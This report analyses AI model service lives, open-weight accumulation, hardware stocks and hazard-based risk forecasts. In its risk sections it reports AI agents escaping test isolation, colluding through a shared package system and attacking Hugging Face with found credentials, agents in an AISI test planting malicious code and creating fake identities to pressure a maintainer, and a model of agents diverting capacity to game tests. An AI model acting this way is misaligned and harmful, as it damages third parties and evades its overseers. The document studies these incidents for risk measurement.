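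A list of current models has the opposite bias, because it overrepresents long-lived models. Suppose a developer releases 20 models a year, half of which last two months and half 34 months. The mean lifetime is 18 months, so 30 models are available at a time on average, but only about two of them are short-lived. An estimate of typical lifetimes based on the list would miss most of the short-lived models, even though they make up half of all releases.

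Anthropic's record is complete enough for a full balance of releases and withdrawals. The table counts models on its API, using launch dates where these are clear from the company's schedule.

| Year to November 17 | In service at the start | Released | Withdrawn | In service at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 2026 | 9 | 17 | 7 | 19 |

Some of the 17 may be variants of the same model, since three pairs have identical dates. Even so, Anthropic released far more models in the second year, and the number in service doubled. Models also stayed in service for less time. The median life was about 16 months for the six versions dated 2024, and the Kaplan–Meier median is 13 months for the seven dated 2025, five of which had left service or were due to leave.

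At 17 releases a year, with each model available for 13 months, the stock would settle at about 18 models, close to the 19 that Anthropic already offers. The number of hosted models can therefore level off about a year after the release rate stops growing, while the stock of chips would take a decade or more.

Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones, so a model's service life depends partly on the release rate. If a company had room for only a fixed number of models, doubling its release rate would halve each model's service life and leave the stock unchanged. A pause in releases might not shrink the stock either, because the company would have less reason to withdraw older models. A forecaster who assumes a lower release rate should therefore consider assuming a longer service life.

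### Predicting withdrawals from published schedules

Anthropic publishes the earliest date on which it might withdraw each model, apparently one year after launch. These dates have been useful so far. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 on the earliest date given in an older schedule, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 a month after theirs. It was due to withdraw Sonnet 4.5 two months after its earliest date. But Haiku 4.5 was still fully supported a month after its earliest date, and Anthropic had not announced its withdrawal.

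OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview versions may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Its withdrawal schedule as of November 18, 2026 should therefore already list nearly every main model that it will withdraw before mid-May 2027.

Google's dates have been harder to use. In June 2026 it gave October 16 as the earliest possible end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then kept the model until December. It listed no end date for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it replaced in October. Official schedules can also contain mistakes. OpenAI's schedule lists one preview version of GPT-4 twice, with end dates seven months apart.

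Developers tend to withdraw models in batches, and hardware owners may likewise clear out a whole data hall at once. OpenAI removed 15 entries from its API on July 23, 2026 and planned to remove 11 more on October 23, not counting versions that customers had adapted. A constant monthly withdrawal rate would miss these drops but could still give a reasonable average over a year or two.

### When a model has really gone

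A model's name can keep working after the model is withdrawn. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then less than two months old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A count of models in service should therefore leave out Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though its name still works.

A model can also be withdrawn from one platform but remain available on another. Google removed text-embedding-004, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search, from the Gemini API in January 2026, but planned to keep it on its cloud platform until April 2027. Similarly, Anthropic's withdrawal dates don't apply to Amazon's Bedrock service, for which Amazon sets its own.

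Access can also shrink in stages. In September 2026 Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, to have enough capacity for old and new applications. A model can still exist after its provider ends public access. OpenAI may let developers rent dedicated capacity for a model after its official shutdown, and Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

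How long a model remains available differs most between a company's own app and its API. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove several older models from ChatGPT the next month but keep them in the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March. In the table, a model's time in the app and its time in the API are both counted from the date of its first API version. The API column includes planned withdrawals.

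| Model | Months until it left ChatGPT | Months until it leaves the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 21 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 17 |
| Average | 10 | 21 |

These models last about twice as long in the API as in the app. At the same release rate, a developer would therefore offer about twice as many models through the API at any one time. The estimated app lifetimes may be slightly too long, because a model can reach ChatGPT after its API version appears.

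OpenAI can retire models from ChatGPT sooner than from its API because it can move ChatGPT users to a newer model automatically. API customers have to test the replacement and often change their own software. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it.

### How quickly users move on

A model can remain available long after most people have stopped using it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's predecessor, GPT-5.1, had been released through the API eleven weeks earlier, so most of ChatGPT's usage had probably switched to GPT-5.2 in less than three months.

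That figure describes one app whose owner chooses the default model. It counts people, not messages, and leaves out the API, where GPT-4o was still available. It also understates loyalty to the model if many users' plans didn't let them choose it.

To describe use instead of availability, a forecaster can give each model its share s of all traffic and calculate

effective number of models = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

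If 30 models have equal traffic, the effective number of models is 30. If one model gets 80% of the traffic and the other 29 divide the rest equally, the effective number is 1.6. The full list of 30 still matters to someone looking for a particular model, but most users would experience nearly the same system.

Users don't always want to switch to a newer model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying customers said they needed more time and preferred its warmer conversational style. OpenAI adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response, then withdrew GPT-4o again. Forecasts of turnover based only on which model scores highest would not account for these preferences.

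### Losing value to rivals

A model doesn't wear out, but it can lose most of its commercial value when a competitor releases a better one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build an economic model around this effect. They treat the general ability of a company's AI as a stock, K, which changes according to

change in K = F(C, D) − δ(t) × K

Here F is the new ability that the company produces from computing power C and data D, and it also depends on the company's research. Zhang and Zhang assume that extra computing power can only partly make up for a lack of data. The loss rate δ(t) varies over time because customers judge a company's AI against its rivals', so one company's progress lowers the value of what the others already have.

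Suppose, for illustration, that two companies split the market in proportion to their models' ability. If the models are equally good, each company gets half. If one company doubles its model's ability, the other's share falls to a third, even though the other's model hasn't changed. If the second company then doubles its model's ability too, its share returns to half, and both companies have paid for a better model without gaining market share.

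Zhang and Zhang call this pressure to keep investing the Red Queen effect, and argue that even a market leader's model loses value quickly if the company stops improving it. They support this with a simulation, choosing some of its parameters to match published research. The simulation uses the same mechanisms as their equations, so its figures follow from their assumptions and don't measure how fast real models lose value. Their assumption that customers judge models by relative ability also fits poorly with the users who wanted GPT-4o back.

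They also find that if models improve fast enough from users' feedback, equal competitors can't remain equal and one company eventually takes the market. Fewer companies might then release models, although the winner could still replace its own frequently, as OpenAI already does. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, and by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

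A loss of value leads to withdrawal only if keeping the model costs more than it is worth. A model as large as Kimi K2.6 needs at least eight H100s even when hardly anyone uses it. At $3 an hour for each chip, that server would cost about $210,000 a year, not counting spare machines or engineers' time. A large developer could easily afford that for a few old models, so most of the capacity Anthropic hopes to free is probably serving customers who haven't yet switched.

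### Forecasting how many models developers will release

Developers announce releases a few months ahead at most, so longer forecasts rely on trends. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will be trained with more than a given amount of computation. A model counts as notable if, for example, it is highly cited, widely used or the best at something when it appears.

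Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from hardware cost, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models' training runs will be distributed below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, it draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts those above a given compute threshold. The table gives its scenarios for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In Epoch's data, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass this threshold, in February 2025.

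| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models using over a tenth of the largest run's computation | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| All models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

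In the median scenario, the number of models above the threshold nearly doubles each year, while yearly releases near the frontier grow by only 11%. The threshold stays fixed while the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so ordinary models soon pass a level that only leading models could reach before.

Suppose developers release seven models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, seven more in the next factor of ten below it, and so on. The frontier advances by about two thirds of a factor of ten each year (log₁₀ 4.6 = 0.66). After t years, developers release models above the old threshold at a rate of

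7 × 0.66 × t = 4.6 × t a year

The releases add up to 2.3 × t² models after t years, or about 9 after two years and 37 after four. Developers still release only seven models a year near the frontier. Epoch AI's total grows faster because it expects more models each year, and because more of them are well below the frontier. The acceleration can't last indefinitely, because once nearly every new model passes the threshold, the yearly count can grow only as fast as releases overall, which grow 18% a year in the median scenario.

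The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI warns that regulators with a fixed threshold must either deal with a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run, would keep the number much smaller, but developers might not know in advance whether their models would qualify.

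The forecast for models near the frontier is also uncertain. Epoch AI considers the historical trend weak, and the conservative scenario uses the historical median of three models a year. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the original median and aggressive scenarios would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

The lists of models on providers' APIs can't test this forecast directly, because Epoch AI counts each large training run once. It counts all versions of GPT-4o as one model, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as another, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. Its estimate for 2025 and its growth rate imply about 72 notable models with known training computation in 2026. Anthropic's 17 releases would be almost a quarter of that, but some may share a training run.

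Smaller models are harder to count. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ operations in 2025, only 156 of which were notable. It thinks the true total well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections, so a forecaster interested in every capable model should treat them as a minimum.

The forecast adds up releases and, like Epoch AI's chip sales database, doesn't subtract retirements. If all 235 models in the median scenario were hosted and each lasted 16 months, about 140 would still be in service at the start of 2030. If they were all open-weight, people could still run all 235.

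### Why open-weight models accumulate

Because developers can't recall open-weight models, the withdrawal rate for these models is close to zero. The number available is therefore roughly the sum of all past releases:

available models = hosted releases per year × mean life + all open-weight releases so far

With the 20 hosted releases a year and 1.5-year life from the earlier example, the number of hosted models stays at 30. If developers also release ten open-weight models a year, starting from none, the number of open-weight models reaches 30 after three years and 100 after ten. Those 100 would remain even if developers then stopped releasing open weights. Adding up all open-weight releases gives a slightly high total, because a little-known model can disappear if nobody keeps a copy, though a popular one is unlikely to.

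Böhlen and Krishna (2026) describe this accumulation in *Scrapyard AI* as an opportunity for people who can't afford the newest systems. They used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, to describe mining sites in satellite images. It accepts only ordinary colour images, while the satellites record 13 bands of light, so the researchers first had to process the extra data into a form the model could use. An old model can remain useful even if it takes more work to use. Their paper is an essay about one project and doesn't measure how many people reuse old models.

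Hosted models can go away, although Böhlen and Krishna include them in a scrapyard and write that nothing in it ever truly does. Their project used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check Llama's descriptions. On December 1, 2026, Google began sending API requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot. Anyone repeating the project through that API would now use a different model to check the descriptions, but could still run the same version of Llama.

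A count of the open-weight models in a public repository shows what people have released, but not what they run. Downloads are a better guide to interest, but one person may download a file repeatedly, and a company can run thousands of copies after downloading it once. Use of an old model can also rise again, for example if old chips become cheap or a hosted alternative is shut down.

Providers can't always fully recall hosted models either. Zhang and Zhang point out that rivals can steal a model's weights or train another model to imitate its answers. Withdrawing the original doesn't remove a stolen copy, so a hosted model whose weights leak joins the part of the stock that only grows.

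## Turning hardware and deployment totals into risk estimates

If the world's AI hardware doubles, the risk from AI may barely change, double, or much more than double. A forecaster first has to decide which quantity the risk grows with, because hardware, model releases and the number of people able to misuse AI can grow at different rates.

### Four things that risk could grow with

The table lists four possible exposures, each with a harm that would plausibly grow with it.

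| Exposure | Plausible harm | Turnover that reduces the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running copies, or hours of use | An AI agent deletes a company's records by mistake during ordinary work | Withdrawing a faulty model, or retiring chips without replacing them |
| New releases | A new model has a dangerous flaw that its developer's tests missed | A lower release rate; withdrawals only limit the damage afterwards |
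| Actors above a capability threshold | A group with enough chips and a good enough model carries out a large cyberattack | Actors losing their chips or their access to models |
| Accumulated open-weight models | Someone removes an old model's safeguards and uses it to help build a weapon | Almost none |

Even within one company, the exposures can grow at different rates. Anthropic's yearly releases nearly tripled while its number of models in service roughly doubled. Replacing models quickly adds risk if most of the danger comes from undiscovered flaws in new models, but it may lower risk if most of the danger comes from mistakes during use and newer models make fewer of them.

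Hardware turnover can also increase the number of capable actors. Suppose a cloud company sells 50,000 old chips to 50 buyers, and 1,000 chips are enough for a serious attack. The world's installed base hasn't changed, but up to 50 more groups can now carry one out. Better software also reduces the number of chips needed. If that number falls by two thirds each year, an attack that takes 1,000 chips now will take 37 in three years, so an actor could retire most of its chips and still be able to carry it out.

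A forecaster can use several exposures at once by adding up their hazards, as long as the total doesn't count any harm twice. If a flaw in a new model causes accidents during use, those accidents belong under releases or under hours of use, but not both.

### Adding up the hazard

Let E be the exposure and h the hazard per unit of exposure, so that the expected number of harmful events in a short time dt is h × E × dt. If events are independent, the chance of getting through that time without one is 1 − h × E × dt, which is almost exactly e^(−h × E × dt). Multiplying these chances over the whole period adds the exponents together. With H for the total hazard, meaning the sum of h × E × dt over the period,

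chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−H)

Pinter (2026) derives the same formula from two quantities in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an economic model discussed below. In his model, incidents occur at a rate λ per unit of exposure, and each has a chance s of spreading into a loss for everyone, so h = s × λ. Separating the two helps when a forecaster has some evidence about how often incidents happen but has to guess how often one would spread.

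Suppose developers release 100 models a year and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes, H, is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the risk of at least one is 63%. The risk is below 100% because the average of one comes from some futures with several catastrophes and others with none.

Now suppose the chance per release falls steadily and halves every year. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.1 ÷ ln 2 = 0.144, which gives a risk of about 13%, even though releases never stop. Half of that hazard comes in the first year. (If the chance instead stayed at 0.1% until the end of the first year and then fell in yearly steps, the total would be 0.2 and the risk 18%.)

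More generally, let exposure grow at a continuous rate g while the hazard per unit falls at a rate d. If the hazard starts at h₀ × E₀ a year, the total over all time is

H = h₀ × E₀ ÷ (d − g)

as long as d is larger than g. Total hazard therefore stays finite when the hazard per unit falls faster than exposure grows. If it doesn't, H grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

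| Exposure | Yearly growth | Fall in hazard per unit needed each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models released | 18% | More than 15% |
| Installed hardware | 2.6-fold | More than 62% |
| Effective capacity, if software efficiency triples | 7.8-fold | More than 87% |

The total risk depends heavily on the size of the margin between d and g. With an initial hazard of 1% a year, a margin of 0.1 gives a total risk of about 10%, while a margin of 0.01 gives 63%. If the margin keeps shrinking, the sum of the yearly hazards may grow without limit even though the hazard falls every year. This happens, for example, if the hazard is 10% in the first year, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on.

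None of these growth rates can last forever. Once exposure levels off, the total hazard over time stays finite as long as the hazard per unit keeps falling at any constant percentage rate.

When exposure accumulates, the annual risk can rise even if the number of releases per year stays constant. Suppose developers release ten open-weight models a year, starting from none, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe for as long as people can run it. The cumulative hazard after t years is 0.005 × t², which gives a 39% chance of catastrophe within ten years and 86% within twenty. If better defences halved the chance per model every year, the risk over all time would be about 2%.

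### Why copies are not independent

Copies of a model have the same weights, and often the same instructions, tools and tasks, so whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect thousands at once.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared system for installing software. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

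A forecaster could calculate very different attack rates from these numbers. The attackers were 58% of the agents that used the message board but under 4% of all the agents OpenAI launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Whether an agent joined depended heavily on what the other agents were doing, so none of these figures is a fixed chance that one copy will attack somebody.

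Suppose that, before the test, each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of joining such an attack. If the agents were independent, about 1.2 would join on average, the chance of at least one joining would be 70%, and 700 attackers would be practically impossible. If instead a shared flaw made 700 agents join whenever it took effect, it would only have to take effect in about one of every 580 tests to produce the same average. Assuming independence when the flaw is shared would therefore overstate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 400 and miss almost all the risk of a large one.

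If a flaw is present with probability f, and each copy fails at a yearly rate h when the flaw is there, the risk in a year is

f × (1 − e^(−h × copies))

The risk can't exceed f, however many copies run. Beyond a certain point, extra copies mainly make an incident larger, and new releases become the better measure of exposure because each new model is another chance for a serious flaw. But models can share flaws. The agents in the July test came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, so dividing work among models doesn't guarantee that failures will be independent.

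Communication among agents can increase the risk as well as the scale. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. It later found a way to use a malicious dataset to extract information from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced and shared the method, hundreds switched to the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

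Suppose an attack needs two discoveries, and each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them makes both is 0.12%. If they share what they find, the chance that the group makes both is 49%. Risk can therefore grow much faster than the number of agents when they can work together.

Shared services can spread a failure even if agents act separately. Pinter's example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, after which researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied. Treating those as 759 independent failures would badly overstate how often updates go wrong. The formula 1 − e^(−H) still works for events like this if H counts separate causes and the damage from each cause is estimated separately.

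### Why a test result is not a deployment rate

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

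AISI gives the number of runs for two of the seven models and says that GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. The other 17 actions, and therefore the other nine runs, involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% |

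The overall 8% depends on how many times AISI happened to run each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and found the same rate for each, the overall figure would have been about 3%. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

If all 122 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be roughly 4% to 14%. The true uncertainty is greater because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

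Multiplying the number of agent runs that users start by AISI's 8% rate would be a serious misuse of the result. For a million runs a day, it would predict about 80,000 with unsanctioned actions. AISI tested configurations that aren't commercially available, deliberately opening internet access and switching off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

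A better calculation would separate the runs that resemble the test from the rest:

expected incidents = similar runs × test rate + other runs × rate in ordinary use

If ten of the million daily runs resembled the test, they would contribute about one incident a day. Nobody has measured how many do, and the test provides no estimate of the incident rate among the other 999,990. Even a very low rate among them could produce more incidents than the ten similar runs.

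The test is much better evidence that the behaviour is possible than of how common it is in ordinary use. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Repeating the test with one condition changed at a time would show by what factor each condition changes the rate. Those factors might carry over to ordinary use better than the 8% does, though that would need testing too.

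### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases cover ordinary use, but they seldom record how much use there was. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Incidents per use fell by 40% if AI use grew 2.6-fold in that time, but rose by about 30% if use grew by only 20%. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* calls the missing figure for AI use the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field.

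Incident counts are uncertain, partly because databases define incidents differently. According to Help Net Security, the OECD's monitor has recently averaged over 300 incidents a month, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. TIME notes that growing media coverage explains part of the rise in reports.

An incident enters a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as a cause and records it, and the database then picks up the record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps as a series of filters whose biases multiply. If each step catches half of the incidents that reach it, the database contains about 6% of them. If detection then improves from 50% to 80%, the count rises by 60% even if AI has become no more harmful.

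Some incidents are also more likely than others to pass the filters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event anyone would report. One product can also account for many of the reports, so the count doesn't show how many separate failures there were. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company except Alphabet in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator. Databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and OpenAI has many users, so its high count doesn't show that its systems are unusually dangerous.

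A measure of use helps less if incident reporting changes at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares incidents with usage for insurance purposes. Public attention can make incidents and usage appear to rise together, while incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is probably by far the stronger effect. If so, incidents per use could appear to fall when only reporting had fallen.

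In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to judge whether a type of incident was rare, spreading quickly or well established. They divided incident counts by proxies for exposure, used Google search data to adjust for public attention, and corrected for late reports. For self-driving cars, they compared the stages inferred from the AI Incident Database alone with those inferred from accident reports that California requires. The two agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a score of 0.062, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

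Events during testing are especially likely to be missing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classes only 2% of the AI Incident Database's entries as pre-deployment, yet the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI both happened during tests. Mandatory reporting may help fill such gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites the example of the EU AI Act, which requires companies whose systems pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to regulators. If those companies also reported hours of use, regulators could calculate the number of incidents per hour.

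Even perfect records are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If 1,000 releases had passed without one, the 95% upper limit on the risk would still be about 0.3% per release. That is three times the rate that gave a 63% risk over ten years in the earlier example.

### A loss that also cuts AI capacity

The calculations so far assume that exposure grows regardless of losses. In Pinter's model, a loss leaves people with less money for new AI capacity, and this temporarily lowers the risk of another loss.

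Firms in the model give their computing capacity to AI agents, which split it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. The agents value both the firm's profit and their score on this task. The probability of a loss that affects everyone is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity that agents divert to the unauthorised task and ξ measures how dangerous that diversion is. Risk therefore grows with diverted capacity, which need not grow in proportion to the installed base.

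The market partly limits diversion. When less AI does useful work, firms want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI then adds more profit, so the agents have a stronger reason to work.

In the dynamic version, Pinter starts with a steady state in which agents divert 10% of capacity, then supposes that a loss destroys 20% of one period's income. Solving his equations two periods further gives the last two rows of the table.

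| Period | AI capacity | Share diverted | Chance of a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut in capacity | 1.00 | 10.0% | 4.88% |
| One period after the loss | 0.80 | 7.5% | 2.97% |
| Two periods after | 0.93 | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Three periods after | 0.98 | 9.8% | 4.7% |

About half of the initial fall in risk comes from having less capacity. If agents had still diverted 10% of the reduced capacity, the chance of a loss would have been 3.92%. The other half comes from scarcity, which makes a unit of useful AI work about 14% more valuable and so reduces the share that agents divert. Both effects fade as capacity grows back.

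The result depends heavily on how quickly hardware wears out. Pinter assumes that all AI capacity lasts one period, so the next period's capacity must come entirely from new investment. Households in his model invest a fixed share of their income because they have logarithmic utility (each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them) and AI's share of output is constant. A 20% fall in income therefore cuts capacity by 20%. If owners instead replaced 30% of a constant stock each period, a 20% cut in purchases would shrink the stock by only 6%. With 6% less capacity, the chance of a loss under his equations is about 4.3%.

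For chips that stay in service for several years, a period in the model would have to last several years too.

Pinter also assumes that no further losses occur during the recovery, that productivity stays constant, and that each new unit of capacity brings its own opportunity for diversion. Better software could restore effective capacity well before owners had replaced the hardware. In the model, the loss is recoverable because households keep 80% of their income, and no catastrophe permanently ends investment.

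Even with these assumptions, the dip only slightly reduces cumulative risk. The chance of at least one loss over ten periods is 39% at the steady-state hazard, and about 37% if those periods start just after the cut in capacity.

The starting figure of 4.88% is only illustrative. To look for more plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models for their assessments, three times each. Their central answers imply a yearly loss probability of 0.1% to 1.3%, but two of their more extreme scenarios imply about 68% and 83%. These are opinions from language models, and he suggests measuring how much capacity agents actually divert as a possible next step.

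In this model, the same amount of hardware can lead to different levels of risk, so an accurate count of chips would not show which level to expect. In a version where a common loss destroys 99% of output, agents may divert either 3% or 87% of the same installed capacity. The chance of a loss is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. If agents expect a loss, they care less about future profits, so they divert more and make the loss more likely.

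## Testing which factors change the long-run outcome

A forecast of AI capacity and risk has many uncertain inputs, and some hardly affect the result. To find the inputs that matter, a forecaster can run a baseline, then change one input at a time and compare each result with the baseline.

### Five changes to one baseline

In the baseline, inflow (g = 1.10) and software efficiency both triple every year, and owners retire chips at a rate of δ = 0.1. Effective capacity therefore grows about ninefold a year.

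For illustration, the baseline also assumes that developers release ten models a year and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which adds up to 1% a year. Everyday use of AI adds another 1% in the first year. Use grows with effective capacity, but the hazard per unit of use falls by eight ninths each year, which cancels that growth and keeps the hazard from use at 1% a year. The total hazard over six years is then 0.12, which gives an 11.3% risk of catastrophe.

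| Change to the baseline | Effective capacity after 3 years (baseline = 1) | After 6 years (baseline = 1) | Risk over 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 11.3% |
| Owners never retire another chip (δ = 0) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 11.7% |
| Inflow doubles each year instead of tripling | 0.43 | 0.13 | 8.6% |
| Software efficiency rises sixfold a year | 8 | 64 | 62% |
| Developers release half as many models | 1 | 1 | 8.6% |
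| Hazard per release and per unit of use halves at once | 1 | 1 | 5.8% |

Even an unlimited service life adds only 9% to the installed base, about as much as one month of growth. Retirements would matter more if purchases levelled off.

Slower growth in inflow takes longer to show but has a much larger effect. The shortfall compounds, leaving the stock 57% below the baseline after three years and 87% below it after six. An error in the growth rate therefore distorts the estimated stock more each year, while the effect of an error in the retirement rate soon levels off as long as purchases keep growing.

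The 62% figure for faster software depends on the strong assumption that safety work doesn't speed up along with the software. Effective capacity would grow 18-fold a year, so the hazard per unit of use would have to fall by about 94% a year, instead of 89%, to offset this growth. If risk grew with the number of chips instead of the work they do, the figure would stay at 11.3% even with faster software.

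A one-time safety improvement reduces the risk less than one that repeats. Halving the hazard once cuts the risk to 5.8%, while an extra halving every year would cut it to 2.8%. Releasing fewer models has a smaller effect here because it doesn't change the hazard from everyday use.

The changes in the table aren't equally likely or equally hard to bring about, so the table is a better guide to which inputs to research than to which policies would work best.

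### Losing chips compared with losing a year of purchases

Suppose a disaster destroys half the world's AI chips, but owners keep installing new ones on the original schedule. If the stock was 1 just before the loss, then t years later it is

K(t) = e^(1.1 × t) − 0.5 × e^(−0.1 × t)

The stock returns to 1 after 0.36 years, or about four months. Recovering from even a 90% loss would take less than seven months. The stock is still below where it would have been without the loss, but that gap also shrinks quickly in percentage terms, because the lost chips would have been a shrinking share of the total.

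If nothing is destroyed but nobody installs a new chip for a year, the long-run outcome depends on whether purchases restart at their old level or at the level they would have reached without the pause.

| Event | Stock after 1 year, compared with no event | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the stock is lost | 85% | 99% |
| One-year stop, then purchases return to their original schedule | 30% | 94% |
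| One-year stop, then purchases resume where they left off | 30% | 33% |

In the last case, the whole path shifts about a year later, and as long as growth continues, the stock stays at about a third of what it would have been. A forecaster judging an interruption should therefore ask whether suppliers kept expanding during it. Purchases could return to the original schedule if construction of chip factories and power lines continued, but the delay would probably last if construction stopped too.

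If software kept improving threefold a year, a one-year delay in hardware would set effective capacity back by only about six months.

Similarly, in a simulation of large losses of AI hardware, a country that lost even most of its chips at once soon made up for most of the damage with new purchases. An early interruption of supply delayed AI development by up to nearly ten times as long as a one-time loss did. Interruptions late in development had less effect, since most of the necessary hardware was already running.

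That simulation takes world inflow from Dean's forecast for AI 2027, so it also assumes rapid growth. At his growth rate of about 2.2-fold a year, replacing half the stock takes about six months. If inflow grew at g = 0.2, or 22% a year, it would take 21 months. The result also requires buyers to keep buying after a large loss, which they might not do if they expected another.

### If nobody bought new chips again

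If hardware purchases stopped permanently, the hardware stock would halve in 6.9 years at a retirement rate δ of 0.1 and in 2.3 years at 0.3. If software efficiency tripled each year, effective capacity would still grow 2.7-fold a year at the lower retirement rate and 2.2-fold at the higher one. Efficiency would have to rise by only 11% or 35% a year, respectively, to offset retirements.

The difficult question is whether software would keep improving that fast, since part of the recent progress may have come from researchers having more chips each year. Suppose that every chip-year of research adds the same absolute amount to efficiency. Efficiency then triples every year while the stock of chips triples, but it slows as soon as the stock stops growing:

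yearly gain in efficiency = 1.1 × chips remaining

where efficiency and chips both equal 1 at the start of the halt.

A more pessimistic assumption comes from the online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. One commenter said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing power or scale. If that share of progress stopped completely, efficiency would grow at a tenth of its old continuous rate, or 12% a year.

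| Software progress after the halt | Effective capacity after 3 years, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still threefold a year | 20 | 11 |
| Same absolute gain per chip-year | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of the old rate | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.74 | 0.41 |

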